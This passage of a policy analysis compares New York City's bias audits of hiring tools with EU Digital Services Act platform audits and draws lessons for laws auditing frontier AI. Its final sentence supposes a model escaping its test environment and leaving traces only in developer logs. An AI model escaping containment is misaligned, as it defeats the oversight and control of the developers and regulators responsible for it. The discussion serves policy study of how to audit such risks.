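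The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some helped clients prepare for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on reducing bias and some certified other people's audits. A few thought auditors could give advice and still be independent, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Groves and colleagues also heard of early audits that employers did in-house because they considered another department independent. The city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, but the city does not approve auditors in advance.

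Auditors did see some benefits. One said the audits got clients to describe their AI systems in a single document, so that staff outside the technical team could question how the company used the systems. Such benefits depend on employers being willing to be audited.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Eleven auditors did the work, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports.

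In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because the earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. A company can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even when a critic is right that its audit shows a possible problem.

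Missing data is a more serious weakness. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits reported gaps of this kind. Some had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* other applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

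*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.85. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 34 out of 130 and the ratio would fall to 0.65. If the tool selected them instead, the ratio would rise to 1.23.

Under such extreme assumptions, the researchers found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that people with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else. The lower figure is more realistic, but it is still too high to support a confident claim of fairness.

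The rules themselves permit other gaps. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically sound, because a ratio based on a handful of people means little, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

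An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people. Some auditors and vendors still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases".

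The law does not make it easy to see whether tools are improving either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a successor in 2024. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or skipped the audit. Some companies also erased earlier results by posting each new report at the same web address. A public register that kept every version would solve this problem cheaply.

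### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews public agencies, published an assessment of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The assessment called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city had relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the enforcing agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a hotline that routed every call correctly would have received few complaints, because the city asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, and applicants who have received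 no notice usually do not know that a tool was used.

The city had also examined 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. One company might account for several of these, and nobody had established that they were actual violations. But the gap is too large for differences in judgement alone to explain. The city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

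All 32 companies had published something, so the review shows how the city treated employers that were trying to comply, or appeared to be. It does not show how many employers that published nothing should have had an audit.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and misroutes most of them will see little evidence of non-compliance even if it is widespread. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, the recommendation most likely to reach the silent employers. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, one of the main sellers of these audits, so their firm benefits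 when employers expect stricter enforcement.

Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the agency had already reviewed 32 companies without a complaint about each one.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A determined agency could demand internal records and settle some cases, but it would still have to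 prove how much weight each employer gave to a score.

### How the EU audits large platforms

The DSA avoids this uncertainty about who is covered. Its audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Anyone can therefore see that Facebook, TikTok and Google Search need an audit, and a missing report would be obvious.

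These companies must assess every year how their services could contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Their other duties include explaining why they removed a post and keeping a public archive of advertisements. Article 37 of the DSA requires each company to hire and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance with all these duties.

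For each duty, the auditor examines the company's controls, tests whether they work and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". She recommends changes where the result is not fully positive, and if she cannot reach a conclusion, she must explain why. The company then has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or justify doing something else. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission receives the full version.

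A duty to reduce systemic risk is much harder to audit than a duty to keep an archive. The Commission's detailed rules, adopted in October 2023, require reasonable assurance and require the company to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor can object to those benchmarks, but she has little else to judge the company by when the law requires only "reasonable" measures. She faces much the same difficulty as an auditor of Alder's safety framework, although the DSA at least lets her conclude that the company's measures are inadequate.

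The overall opinion is also much less informative than the separate conclusions, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each one would have a 92 per cent chance of a negative opinion.

### The auditors and their critics

The first platforms to come under the DSA published their audits in late November 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google and Meta and KPMG auditing TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which also does many of New York's bias audits, examined Wikipedia. Auditors found fault with how platforms met particular duties, but some declined to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since a regulator might soon contradict them, but it left readers without an independent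 view of some of the most disputed questions.

EY was already the financial auditor of both Google's parent company and Meta. The DSA bars an auditor from selling the company other services connected with the audited matters for a year before and after the audit, and from auditing it for more than ten consecutive years. It allows the same firm to audit the company's accounts. A firm that does both audits knows the company and has experience testing controls, but it also has more to lose by displeasing the client.

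Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, even classify these auditors as "internal" because they have a contract with the company they examine. The label is confusing, since the auditors are not employees and the law calls them independent. But the concern behind it is reasonable, because the platform selects and pays them. Hartmann and colleagues report other scholars' warning about "audit capture", in which a large platform uses its market power to influence the firms that audit it.

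Outsiders cannot easily tell what the audits cost. Article 37 requires a report to include the auditor's methods and a declaration of interests, among other things, but not the fee. Publishing the fee would help readers judge whether the auditor had the resources to do a thorough job, and would give other legislatures a better basis for cost estimates than the guesses in the American debate.

The Commission can investigate a company without waiting for an auditor to find a violation. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, after its own investigation, it fined X €120 million over a misleading verification badge, a defective advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. Even a lenient audit is useful to a regulator with these powers, because it gives investigators a detailed account of the company's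 controls to check.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives outsiders a separate way to examine platforms. Researchers apply for internal data to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks or the measures against them, and they must publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, but it has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

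A simpler right covers information already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Both universities and nonprofit groups can use it. Hartmann and colleagues want journalists and campaign groups to have access to internal data too.

The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the platforms' duties began. Platforms have also resisted the simpler right of access to public data. The Commission fined X partly for hindering the use of public data, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too difficult to obtain. A right of access therefore needs enforcement at least as much as an audit duty does.

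### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

New York's experience weakens the argument that the lack of standards is the main obstacle to compulsory audits. Local Law 144 has a precise formula that any competent statistician can apply, but its audits were often uninformative because employers decided whether they were covered, vendors controlled the data and the city seldom checked. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that even the city's detailed rules left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law on frontier models would have to settle the same matters without a formula to start from.

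Illinois could have the same problem with silence on a smaller scale. The law there covers so few companies that people would notice if OpenAI published nothing. But if a less prominent developer published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the law or had kept all its models below the compute threshold. Legislators could remove the doubt by making every AI developer above the revenue threshold file a signed statement of how much compute its largest training run used, even if it claims to be exempt. New York could similarly ask every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and how much weight it gives the tool's score.

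The impact ratio itself does not suit audits of frontier AI, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Frontier auditors also do not face quite the same problem with vendors, since the developer they examine owns the model and the records. That problem would arise again if a law required an audit of a hospital or employer that had built its system on someone else's model.

The DSA is a closer precedent for frontier AI. It covers a few rich companies, requires them to assess broad risks that nobody can measure exactly, and has auditors examine their procedures. A frontier law could copy its requirements that auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty and that companies respond to the audit within a month, neither of which is in the Illinois Act. The Commission would be harder to replicate, because it has specialist staff, powers of inspection and much larger fines than Illinois.

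Article 40 of the DSA is useful mainly as a model for deciding who gets access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators apply to the developer, whereas under the DSA a public regulator approves the researcher and the platform has to justify its objections. The same procedure could give researchers records of how people use chatbots, with names removed. It would be less useful for the risks that most worry legislators working on frontier AI, because a platform's harms appear in what millions of users see, while a model that escapes its test environment may leave traces only in the developer's logs.
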